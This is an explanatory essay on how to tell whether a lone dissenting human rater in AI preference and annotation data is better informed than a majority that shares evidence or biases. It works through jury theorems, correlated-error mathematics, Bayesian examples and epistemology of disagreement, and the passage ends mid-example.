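# When disagreement among human raters shows better-informed judgement rather than shared bias

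## What a dissenting rating can mean

Raters, or annotators, are people whose judgements developers use to train and test AI systems. Some label items, for example by marking a website comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Others compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Raters often disagree, and developers usually go with the majority. This works well when only a few raters are wrong, but it fails when most make the same mistake and a few know better. The vote count can be identical in both cases.

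In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot whether she can take a certain painkiller while she is on a blood thinner. Answer A is five paragraphs long, explains in a confident tone how each drug works, and ends with a dose. Answer B advises her in two sentences to take nothing until she has asked a pharmacist. Four of five raters prefer A, and the dissenter prefers B. Nobody has checked whether the dose in A is safe for this user.

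### From five votes to a reward model

Each rater sees the prompt, both answers and instructions that ask for, say, the more "helpful" answer, then clicks a choice. The two answers and the judgement form a preference pair. Majority vote turns the five clicks into one label, "A is better". Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds three assumptions in it: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining raters' answers recovers the truth where they differ.

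After the vote, the pair gets the same label as if all five raters had preferred A. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, describe the same loss in the detection of sexist comments. With three raters per comment, two votes for "sexist" produce the same label as three, and a model that agrees with the dissenting rater is marked wrong. In the painkiller case, a reward model that ranked B first would also be marked wrong, even if the dose in A were dangerous.

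*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that major public preference datasets contain either one rater's judgement or a single merged label. MultiPref is an exception, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagree 50.1% of the time, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), so a tie-breaking rule decides the experts' "majority" in about half the cases.

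### Why one rater might dissent

A dissenting rating may be informed, meaning that it arises because the dissenter has relevant evidence, skill or concepts that the majority lacks. For example, a rater who used to work in a pharmacy may recognise that the dose given in a response is risky for anyone on a blood thinner. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives a similar example of an evaluator who spots a subtle privacy risk in a system's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. The other evaluators overlook the risk, so she votes alone, and whoever reads the results may well take her for an outlier.

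She may also know the same things as the others but have different priorities. All five could agree that A is more complete and B more cautious, while she alone puts caution first. Or she may share their priorities but have a different threshold, because she wants stronger grounds before a chatbot names a dose. With few raters, it is hard to tell whether a dissent reflects such a difference or a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, with three raters per post, and lists among its limitations that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in threshold or one person's misreading.

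A rater may also dissent because she read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If the dissenter took it to mean "safe to act on", she and the other four raters answered different questions. Asking her again would not reveal this, because she would give the same answer for the same reason.

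The dissenter may also have been careless, skimming or hitting the wrong button at the end of a long batch. Or she may have had no opinion and given an answer only because the form required one, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues recount a study by Converse (1964), who asked the same people the same political questions at different times and found very little correlation between their answers on several issues. Majorities contain such raters too, so there is little reason to suspect only the dissenter of inattention. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

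### Why four might agree

Each of the four raters may have seen for herself that A is better. One may have checked the dose against the leaflet in the packet, for example, while another knew the pharmacology. Agreement is most informative in this case. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that when people reach a conclusion through different reasoning or evidence, their agreement supports it more strongly, other things equal, than agreement in a less varied group.

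Alternatively, all four looked up the question on the same search engine and read the same page. Their votes then rest on one piece of evidence. The page may well be right, but if it is wrong, all four votes will be too.

The remaining possibility is a shared distortion, an influence that pushes many raters towards the same wrong judgement, so that adding raters does not cancel it. In this case, length or confident tone could be acting as a cue, a feature that sways raters without bearing on the right answer. Length is harder to classify this way because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needs.

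A better-documented distortion occurs in a different kind of task, where raters check a machine's suggested labels instead of producing their own. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes how these raters are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work that disagreeing would take. Ten raters may therefore all confirm the same machine error.

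Specialists' judgements can be distorted too. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and lay workers which relation, if any, a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence stated only that a physician was the first to identify "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. Because the experts knew that one causes the other, they marked the sentence as stating this. The lay workers read it more literally and did not.

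Any of these explanations for the four raters' votes can be true alongside any of the explanations for the fifth's, so proof that length swayed the four would not show that the fifth knew better. A dissenter can judge independently and still be wrong, for example if she looked the dose up in an outdated handbook while the other four relied on sound current advice. A dissenter can also share the majority's bias and differ from it only by chance. If length influences all five equally, so that each independently has an 80% chance of choosing the longer answer whatever it contains, exactly one of them will choose the shorter answer in about 41% of pairs (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2). On the next pair, any lone dissenter will probably be someone else.

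### Fact, taste and the questions in between

The meaning of "better informed" depends on the question. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) contrasts "What is the capital of Italy?" with "Is this comment toxic?". A single correct label makes sense for the first question but often not for the second. The contrast is useful but too coarse, because many questions that sound like matters of opinion depend partly on facts.

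Whether the dose in A is safe with this blood thinner is a question of fact, so the answer does not depend on the rater. On such a question, a better-informed rater has evidence or skill that makes their judgement more likely to be true. Researchers can test that against a reference answer based on something other than the vote being tested, such as a later outcome or a careful expert review. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that specialists who label clinical data disagree in ways that carry information. They object to a common assumption in AI research that disagreement deserves attention only on subjective tasks and is error wherever there is a fact. They seem right, because informed dissent has its clearest meaning on factual questions, the only ones on which a majority can be plainly mistaken.

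Whether a remark is demeaning to its target depends partly on facts: what the phrase means among the people who use it, whether it echoes an older insult, and how its targets usually take it. It also depends on how much of this a remark needs before "demeaning" is the right word. Bazaid and Zubiaga count a comment as sexist if it demeans women, discriminates against them, reinforces stereotypes about them or justifies harm to them. A rater who misses what a phrase implies in Egyptian Arabic lacks a fact needed to apply this definition.

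Bazaid and Zubiaga's recruitment shows how researchers act on such a judgement. In a first pilot they selected raters by country of residence alone, and some participants' labels diverged markedly from the rest. One of these participants had a different nationality, and another was a national who had been born and lived outside the region. The researchers then required nationality, birthplace and residence all to match. The divergent raters plausibly lacked background, but the reason to think so is what the researchers knew about them, since someone who noticed more than the others could have given the same labels. When two raters both know everything relevant and still disagree about, say, a religious prescription on women's dress, they differ in their values or their threshold for applying a label, and neither is better informed.

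At the far end are questions of taste, such as whether B's dry style is pleasant to read.

The question "Which answer is better?" usually covers all of these at once. The dose is a matter of fact, the style is a matter of taste, and the usefulness of five paragraphs to a worried user is a mix of both. Each rater gives a single vote for all three, so the dissenter may be voting on the dose while the other four vote on the explanation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that when several answers to a prompt are acceptable, it is unclear what the combined label measures.

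For values and tastes, moral philosophy offers another sense of "better informed". A person's informed preference is the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought them through. If one of the four raters who chose A learned that the dose was dangerous, she would presumably switch to B, so B is her informed preference even though she chose A. On this view, the dissenter is better informed if she already votes the way the others would if they knew more. The idea is attractive because it allows for people to be mistaken in their preferences without anyone else dictating what they should value.

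The main objection is that information changes the person who receives it. Someone who has learned a great deal about wine may stop enjoying a bottle she used to love, and it is not obvious that her trained palate should overrule the untrained one. There may also be no single informed preference to discover. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise experiments in which people form their preferences as they choose, and choose differently when "90% survival rate" is reworded as "10% mortality rate" or when the options appear in a different order. If wording and order affect ordinary preferences, then which "informed" preference emerges may depend on how the missing facts are presented. And because nobody can observe the ideally informed rater, anyone who estimates her choice can easily substitute their own.

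The idea that a dissenting rater is better informed holds up fairly well in a modest form, which can be tested by telling a rater about one specific mistake, such as a wrong dose, and seeing whether she changes her vote. When the choice is purely a matter of taste, "better informed" can mean little more than having read both answers to the end.

### High agreement is cheap

Researchers commonly judge the quality of labels by how well raters agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is the consistency of the labels. Validity is a different property: whether the labels capture the thing that the researchers set out to measure. A standard measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

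κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The formula doesn't include the right answers, so two raters who make the same mistake on every item can score 1.

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) uses a classroom example to show how raters can agree and still be wrong. If raters count a student as engaged only when she raises her hand, they will agree very well, but an AI system that learns from their labels will miss every student who is following quietly. The paper also separates noise, which is random variation between judgements of similar cases, from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Adding raters averages out the noise but leaves the bias, which can raise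 agreement when all the raters share it.

Researchers can also create agreement through their instructions to raters. Aroyo and Welty cite the 2002 guidelines of the ACE annotation project, which told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, annotators who read "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" must mark her as being in the capital, although on one clear reading she has just left it. They therefore agree on an answer they may not believe. Thomas and colleagues raise a similar concern about teams that discuss their disagreements until kappa passes some threshold and never report how they settled them.

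Thomas and colleagues still regard persistently low agreement as a clear risk when an application needs stable estimates. They advise also collecting evidence from outside the ratings, for example by testing whether the labels predict the outcome they should predict.

### Disagreement as noise, disagreement as signal

For a long time, machine-learning researchers mostly treated disagreement as noise. They assumed that each item has one correct label, that raters occasionally get it wrong, and that combining their labels removes the errors. Plank describes two practices that go with this view. Researchers aggregate labels, by majority vote or with a statistical model, or they filter out items on which raters disagree. When they define the correct label as the majority's, a dissenting rater is wrong by definition.

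In 2015 Aroyo and Welty wrote that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They gave each sentence to about 15 workers and kept the whole spread of answers, since a wide spread can reveal a vague sentence or a worker who is doing a bad job. They also claimed that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to agreement and consensus, which leaves little room for a majority to be mistaken. Their quality control has the same gap, because they label a worker "low quality" if that worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. If the former pharmacy worker were the only one in the pool, and her training set her apart on most items, she would be labelled low quality.

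Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement among some raters recurs among others. Raters judged on a sliding scale how likely one sentence was to be true given another. The researchers sought 50 raters for each pair of sentences and, after removing unreliable ones, had an average of 39 ratings for each of 496 pairs. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to some of the ratings, then compared how well each predicted ten held-back ratings. For most pairs, the mixture predicted no better. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted better, so the held-back ratings were split in much the same way as the others.

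That is good evidence that random slips don't explain all the disagreement. It doesn't show who was right, because a camp that misreads a sentence in a predictable way will reappear among new raters just as a camp of careful readers will. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expressly avoided defining which inferences people should draw. The same caution applies to a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), where the disagreement came from both ambiguous items and stable tendencies of individual raters, since a stable tendency may be a skill or a bias.

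Plank coined the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Conflicting views can all hold on questions of taste and on some mixed questions, but not on the safety of the dose, however plausible each may look. Plank found that the problem of telling errors from signal had been largely overlooked, and she called for work on it. Three years later, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, still found few models that attempted it. Their own model uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove erratic labels while keeping systematic disagreements, though these can include errors shared by a whole group.

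*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when the task makes raters draw on personal beliefs and experiences. A rater who dissents because she knows the safe dose fits neither category, since she has made no mistake and the safety of a dose is not a matter of personal belief. If the developers in the painkiller case treat her vote as noise, they record A. If they treat it as signal, they may record 80% for A and 20% for B. That is more informative, but it doesn't show that she was better informed, because they would record the same split if the dose were harmless and the fifth rater had pressed the wrong button.

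## How much a majority proves when raters share evidence or errors

A record of 80% for A and 20% for B does not show how strongly the four votes support A. Probability theory can quantify that support, given a few assumptions about how the raters reached their judgements.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each member has the same probability p > ½ of choosing correctly, and that the members' judgements are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1.

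Take five raters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. The figure rises to about 85% with 25 raters and about 98% with 101. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

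The independence assumption usually takes the form of conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's judgement gives no further information about another's. Keeping raters apart does not guarantee this, because they still read the same instructions and may rely on the same search result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists causes that affect several voters even under a secret ballot, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and distractions such as noise or heat.

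Raters are also no better than chance on some items. In *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely it was that various news headlines were genuine. Half were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the social groups involved, such as men and women. On headlines about gender, men were right 52.4% of the time and women 55.4%. With averages so close to chance, most people could have been wrong on many of the headlines. Participants made more errors, for instance, on altered headlines that reported good outcomes for white people, and the researchers found that recurring biases carried over into group decisions.

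The two assumptions, independence and competence, are also hard to satisfy together. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences several raters, including any misleading search result. But when the search result is misleading, raters are likely to be wrong more often than right, so the competence assumption is false. Averaged over all items, the same raters may be right well over half the time, but then their votes are not independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension". It considers the theorem's conclusion of near-certainty untenable, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

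### How many raters do correlated raters count as?

Raters with correlated errors repeat some of each other's mistakes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent raters. The size of the loss follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The average of n raters' errors then has variance

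σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent raters' errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0.3, five raters count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent raters. Ten count as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.3, which is also the rounded ceiling, because m approaches 1/ρ as n grows. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

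Recent measurements come mostly from language models used as judges in place of people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran five small models with two styles of prompt each, making ten judges, on 1,133 preference pairs with reference answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

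Ignoring the correlation between votes on the same pair can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of the dataset and compared two sets of answers. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when it treated each pair as one observation. The two tests almost always agreed on mathematics questions, so the effect of ignoring the correlation depends on the material.

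Other panels of model judges show similar or stronger dependence. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset. None of these figures transfers directly to human raters, who do not share training data but do share instructions, screens and often a culture. The value of 0.3 above is only an illustration.

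### Why the effective number does not predict accuracy

The effective number measures how much information a panel loses through dependence, and a panel that loses a lot can still be accurate. On the 400 pairs that Hossain and colleagues used to compare panels, the three strong judges had an effective number of 1.4 and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Five small models had an effective number of 2.8, but their majority was right only 70.5% of the time. On a dataset about safety, the majority of the three strong judges was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

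Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in the 1990s. Dietrich and List (2004) explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in models like his, the majority's accuracy still converges to 1 if the correlation is not too high. This is consistent with a ceiling of 3.3 effective raters, because the majority is right as long as the share of correct votes stays above half, whatever the exact share.

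Two invented pools of raters have the same average accuracy (70%) and the same error correlation (about 0.11), but their majorities differ in accuracy. In pool one, each rater is right 85% of the time on the easy half of the items and 55% of the time on the other half. In pool two, each rater is right 75% of the time on nine items in ten, but only 25% of the time on the tenth, which is misleading. With very many raters, the majority in pool one would be right on practically every item, while the majority in pool two would be wrong on one item in ten.

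A developer needs to know how raters' errors are distributed as well as how strongly they correlate. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

A developer may know each rater's accuracy but nothing about how their errors are related. For this situation, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation. With two possible states of the world and two actions, one such strategy is to follow a single source and ignore the rest. This is very cautious, since the worst case may be far-fetched, but it shows that justifying a vote count requires some knowledge of how raters' errors are related.

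### Bias, shared variance and individual variance

Dependence is only part of the problem, because raters can also be wrong in the same direction on every item. The expected squared error of an average of n raters has three parts:

b² + c + (v − c)/n

Here b is the bias, the raters' average error over all items. The second term, c, is the covariance between two raters' errors, or the variation they share. In the third term, v is the variance of one rater's errors, so v − c is the variation specific to each rater. Only the third term shrinks as raters are added.

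Suppose raters score, in points, how much better the longer of two answers is. They overrate the longer answer by one point on average, so b² = 1. Each rater's errors have a variance of 4, of which 1.2 is shared, so ρ is still 0.3. One rater's expected squared error is 1 + 1.2 + 2.8 = 5. It falls to 2.76 with five raters and 2.23 with a hundred, but it can't fall below 2.2 however many raters are added. The bias does not affect ρ, so the effective number does not reflect it.

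A cue such as length can enter either of the first two terms. If raters give longer answers an extra point on every question, the effect is a bias. If they do so only on medical questions, where length makes an answer look thorough, the effect also appears as shared variance across the dataset. On any one medical question, though, every rater still scores longer answers higher.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) use this kind of split in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, which compares labels from 32 language models with those that large groups of people gave the same sentences. On three tasks, the models' combined answers matched the spread of human answers about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels would. The researchers estimated that infinitely many models, with the measured bias and covariance held fixed, would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The target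 was the spread of human opinion, so the result measures how well models stand in for people, and any distortion the people shared would count as part of the target.

The same study suggests that money is better spent on raters that make different mistakes than on more raters of the same kind. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate with weaker ones that erred on different items raised the panel's accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

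### When everyone has read the same page

In the painkiller case, all four raters who chose A might have relied on one web page about the drug. Dietrich and List model this situation with a jury whose members all see the same evidence, though they may interpret it independently of one another. The truth influences their votes only through that evidence.

When jurors share evidence, their votes violate Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent given the truth. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty" will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would give the observer no reason to expect this.

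Dietrich and List define a juror's competence as the chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and assume that it exceeds ½ for any body of evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance that the majority matches the ideal reading approaches 1. But the chance that the majority is right about the defendant approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading, because extra jurors can correct each other's misreadings but not misleading evidence.

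Suppose five raters consult the same page to decide whether A or B is the better answer. Pages like it point to the better answer 90% of the time, and each rater interprets the page correctly 70% of the time. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, five votes for A make the odds about 8 to 1 in A's favour. A million unanimous votes would raise them only to 9 to 1, the odds that the page points to the better answer. If the five raters had been fully independent and each right 70% of the time, their unanimous vote would have made the odds about 69 to 1.

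The result applies only while the evidence stays fixed. A sixth rater who reads the same page can at best confirm what it suggests. A rater who phones a pharmacist gains new evidence, and can overturn that conclusion even if she is no cleverer than the others. The weight a lone dissent deserves therefore depends a good deal on whether the rater misread the page or used other evidence.

### Working the five votes by Bayes' rule

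We can treat a shared cue like a shared page. Suppose again that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that A is better are then the probability of the observed votes if A is better, divided by their probability if B is better.

Suppose five raters judge independently, and each has a 0.7 probability of choosing the better of A and B. If A is better, the probability that four particular raters choose A and the fifth chooses B is 0.7⁴ × 0.3. If B is better, it is 0.3⁴ × 0.7. The ratio of the first probability to the second is (0.7/0.3)³, which gives odds of 12.7 to 1 for A. On these assumptions, the dissenter is very probably wrong.

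Now add a cue that favours A, such as its length. The cue is active with probability 0.3, whichever answer is better. When it is active, each rater chooses A with probability 0.9, regardless of quality. When it is inactive, raters are independent and 70% accurate as before. The probability of the 4–1 vote is now a weighted sum, with the inactive case first in each line:

If A is better: 0.7 × (0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.9⁴ × 0.1) ≈ 0.0504 + 0.0197 = 0.0701

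If B is better: 0.7 × (0.3⁴ × 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.9⁴ × 0.1) ≈ 0.0040 + 0.0197 = 0.0237

The odds for A fall to about 3.0 to 1. The second term is the same in both lines, because an active cue produces this vote equally often whichever answer is better. For a unanimous vote that common term is much larger:

If A is better: 0.7 × 0.7⁵ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.1176 + 0.1771 = 0.2948

If B is better: 0.7 × 0.3⁵ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0017 + 0.1771 = 0.1788

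The odds are only about 1.6 to 1, so five votes to none is weaker evidence for A than four to one. Five honest, 70% accurate raters seldom all agree, whereas raters under the influence of the cue do so often. The same calculation for every possible vote gives:

| Votes for A and B | Odds with independent raters | Odds when a cue may favour A | Chance that the cue was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 69 to 1 for A | 1.6 to 1 for A | 75% |
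| 4–1 | 12.7 to 1 for A | 3.0 to 1 for A | 42% |
| 3–2 | 2.3 to 1 for A | 2.1 to 1 for A | 12% |
| 2–3 | 2.3 to 1 for B | 2.3 to 1 for B | 2% |
| 1–4 | 12.7 to 1 for B | 12.6 to 1 for B | 0.1% |
| 0–5 | 69 to 1 for B | 69 to 1 for B | under 0.01% |

The lower half of the table hardly changes. A majority for the short answer is still nearly as strong as evidence, because a cue that favours long answers cannot explain it. A developer who suspects a length cue should therefore distrust only the majorities that favour the longer answer.

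Even with the cue, a 4–1 vote still favours A. The dissenter's vote carries more weight only if we have reason to think she differs from the rest. Suppose we know she is immune to the cue and the other four are ordinary raters. Their four votes then favour A by (0.7 × 0.7⁴ + 0.3 × 0.9⁴) / (0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 0.3 × 0.9⁴), or about 1.8 to 1. If the dissenter's accuracy is 0.7, her vote favours B by 2.3 to 1, so B leads overall by about 1.3 to 1. If her accuracy is 0.9, her vote favours B by 9 to 1, and B leads by about 5 to 1. The two sides balance when her accuracy is about 0.64.

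This result depends mostly on knowing that she is immune. If there was only an even chance beforehand that she was immune, then with an accuracy of 0.7 the odds return to almost even, at 1.1 to 1 for A. Her vote alone cannot establish her immunity, since an ordinary rater sometimes votes for B too. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as her accuracy on other items or an experiment that varies the length of the answers.

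### How far the result depends on the assumptions

If the cue is active only 10% of the time, a 4–1 vote favours A by 6.1 to 1 and a 5–0 vote by 3.4 to 1, so unanimity is still the weaker evidence. But a dissenter who is immune to the cue and has an accuracy of 0.7 no longer outweighs the other four, and A stays ahead by about 1.7 to 1. If the cue is active 1% of the time, unanimity is the stronger evidence, as it usually is, and favours A by 20.7 to 1, compared with 11.5 to 1 for the 4–1 vote.

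The result is more sensitive to the assumption that raters influenced by the cue lose all sensitivity to quality, which seems extreme for length. Suppose instead that when the cue is active (30% of the time, as before), raters choose A with probability 0.95 if it is better and 0.85 if it is not. Unanimity then favours A by 2.6 to 1 and the split by 2.3 to 1, so a dissenting vote no longer makes the majority's answer more credible. That paradox depends on a cue strong enough to override almost everything else. The finding that unanimity is far weaker evidence than 69 to 1 is more robust, because it still holds here.

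Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) study the same effect in *Too good to be true*. In their main example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot comes from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element found in British clay gives the wrong result 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. With repeated positive results, the probability that the pot is British rises, peaks at five positives, and then falls towards 50%. The five-rater case with a cue that is active 1% of the time uses the same numbers.

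The researchers apply the model to police identity parades, using experiments in which witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time when the culprit was present, and picked an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose the odds of guilt start even, and one parade in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Then no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. The researchers also offer a statistical justification for a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant whom all 23 judges condemned. But the reason given in the Talmud passage they quote is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

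Gunn and colleagues also point out that when a contaminated test keeps some accuracy, confidence falls at first, as contamination becomes the more likely explanation, but eventually rises again as the weak signal accumulates. Similarly, a very large unanimous vote among raters could be trustworthy if the cue had not completely overridden their judgement, but five votes are far too few to rely on this.

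More votes from the same pool may never show which label is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a platform that keeps asking new reviewers whether an existing label is right. In their example, an annotator has wrongly preferred the longer of two answers. If the platform treats the reviews as independent, and the reviewers' shared bias is stronger than their ability to recognise the right answer, its confidence in the wrong label approaches certainty as reviews accumulate.

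A platform that allows for the bias avoids this, but it may still be unable to tell whether a label is right. Reviewers may support a wrong label under the bias exactly as often as they would support a right one without it, and then the platform cannot tell the two explanations apart by buying more reviews. With even odds at the start and a 30% chance of bias, its confidence in the wrong label settles at 70% however many reviews it buys. It would need a different kind of check that the bias affects less.

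### Do followers add weight?

Philosophers have debated the same problem about experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it matters that one has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so another follower's agreement gives the layperson no further evidence that he is right. In Bayesian terms, another believer adds weight only if she is more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong.

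We can apply Goldman's test to each successive vote in the cue model above. The first vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.58, the second by 1.21, the third by 1.01, the fourth by 0.93 and the fifth by 0.91. Goldman's followers add nothing, but the fourth and fifth votes here lower the odds, because their agreement makes it more likely that the cue influenced the raters.

David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), replies that people rarely follow others so mechanically. They choose whom to follow, and someone who is good at identifying reliable experts provides evidence by following one. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), argues that a person can base her belief on someone else's and still take responsibility for it by checking it against what she knows and watching for signs of error. Her agreement then adds evidence even though her belief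 is not independent.

A second rater's agreement can add some evidence even when she usually defers to the first. Suppose she sees that the first rater chose A and agrees unless she notices a mistake. If A is better, she always agrees. If B is better, she catches the error 20% of the time. Her agreement then multiplies the odds for A by 1/0.8, or 1.25, whereas agreement from an independent rater with an accuracy of 0.7 would multiply them by about 2.3.

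Goldman's principle survives the objection, since he accepted that partly independent believers add some weight. Coady and Lackey are persuasive about people who choose their sources or check what they hear. Their argument applies less well to raters who share a cue, because such raters have not chosen to rely on anyone and may not know that length is swaying them, which would leave them unable to monitor its influence.

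### Disagreement between equals

A dissenter who learns how the others voted has to decide whether to revise her own judgement. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where peers are people with equally good evidence and equal ability to assess it. A better-informed dissenter is not the majority's peer, because she has evidence or ability that they lack, but there may be no way for her or anyone else to tell.

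David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) uses the example of two friends, both usually right, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Neither can use their own answer as evidence that the other slipped, because the calculation behind it is in doubt. A reason to discount the other person has to be independent of the disputed reasoning.

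Adam Elga takes a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He holds that a person's confidence that she is right should match the probability she would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such a disagreement. Otherwise she could favour herself in every dispute with a peer, count each one as a time she was right, and conclude that she was the better judge without checking any answers.

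Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that a rule requiring two people who disagree to revise their views equally leaves out the original evidence. If one person has assessed that evidence correctly and the other has not, the rule seems to treat good and bad reasoning alike. In Kelly's view, what each should believe depends on all the evidence, including the facts of the case and other people's conclusions about them. A careful reasoner may therefore be entitled to change her view less than a careless one, even if they cannot agree on who reasoned carefully.

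On Elga's and Christensen's approach, if the dissenter in the painkiller case regards the other four as her equals and as independent of one another, she should accept that A is probably better, however sure she felt. But if she knows that they usually chose the longer answer on earlier tasks, she has a reason to discount their votes that does not depend on her opinion of the dose. Their disagreement with her is not such a reason, nor is a general feeling that other people are easily impressed.

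Kelly's view lets the dissenting rater stay more confident in B than Elga's and Christensen's views do. If she correctly recalls why the painkiller is dangerous with a blood thinner, that knowledge is evidence for B, and it still counts when the other four raters disagree. Developers who see only the five votes don't have this evidence, so her reasoning can justify her own confidence without giving them any reason to share it. Kelly's disagreement with Elga and Christensen therefore makes no difference to the developers until the rater tells them what she knows about the drug.

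## Judging a rater by agreement with other raters

If a dissenting rater hasn't explained her vote, developers can still look at how she voted on other items. Few of those items have reference answers either, so developers often check how well she agrees with the other raters. This works when the others are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, but if they share a bias, developers can end up ranking the best rater last.

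### The Dawid–Skene procedure

The standard method comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Estimating the error rates requires the correct labels, which are themselves easier to estimate once the error rates are known, so they start with a guess at the labels and then improve the two estimates in turn.

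In an invented example, five raters compare ten pairs of answers. In each pair, A stands for whichever answer received more votes.

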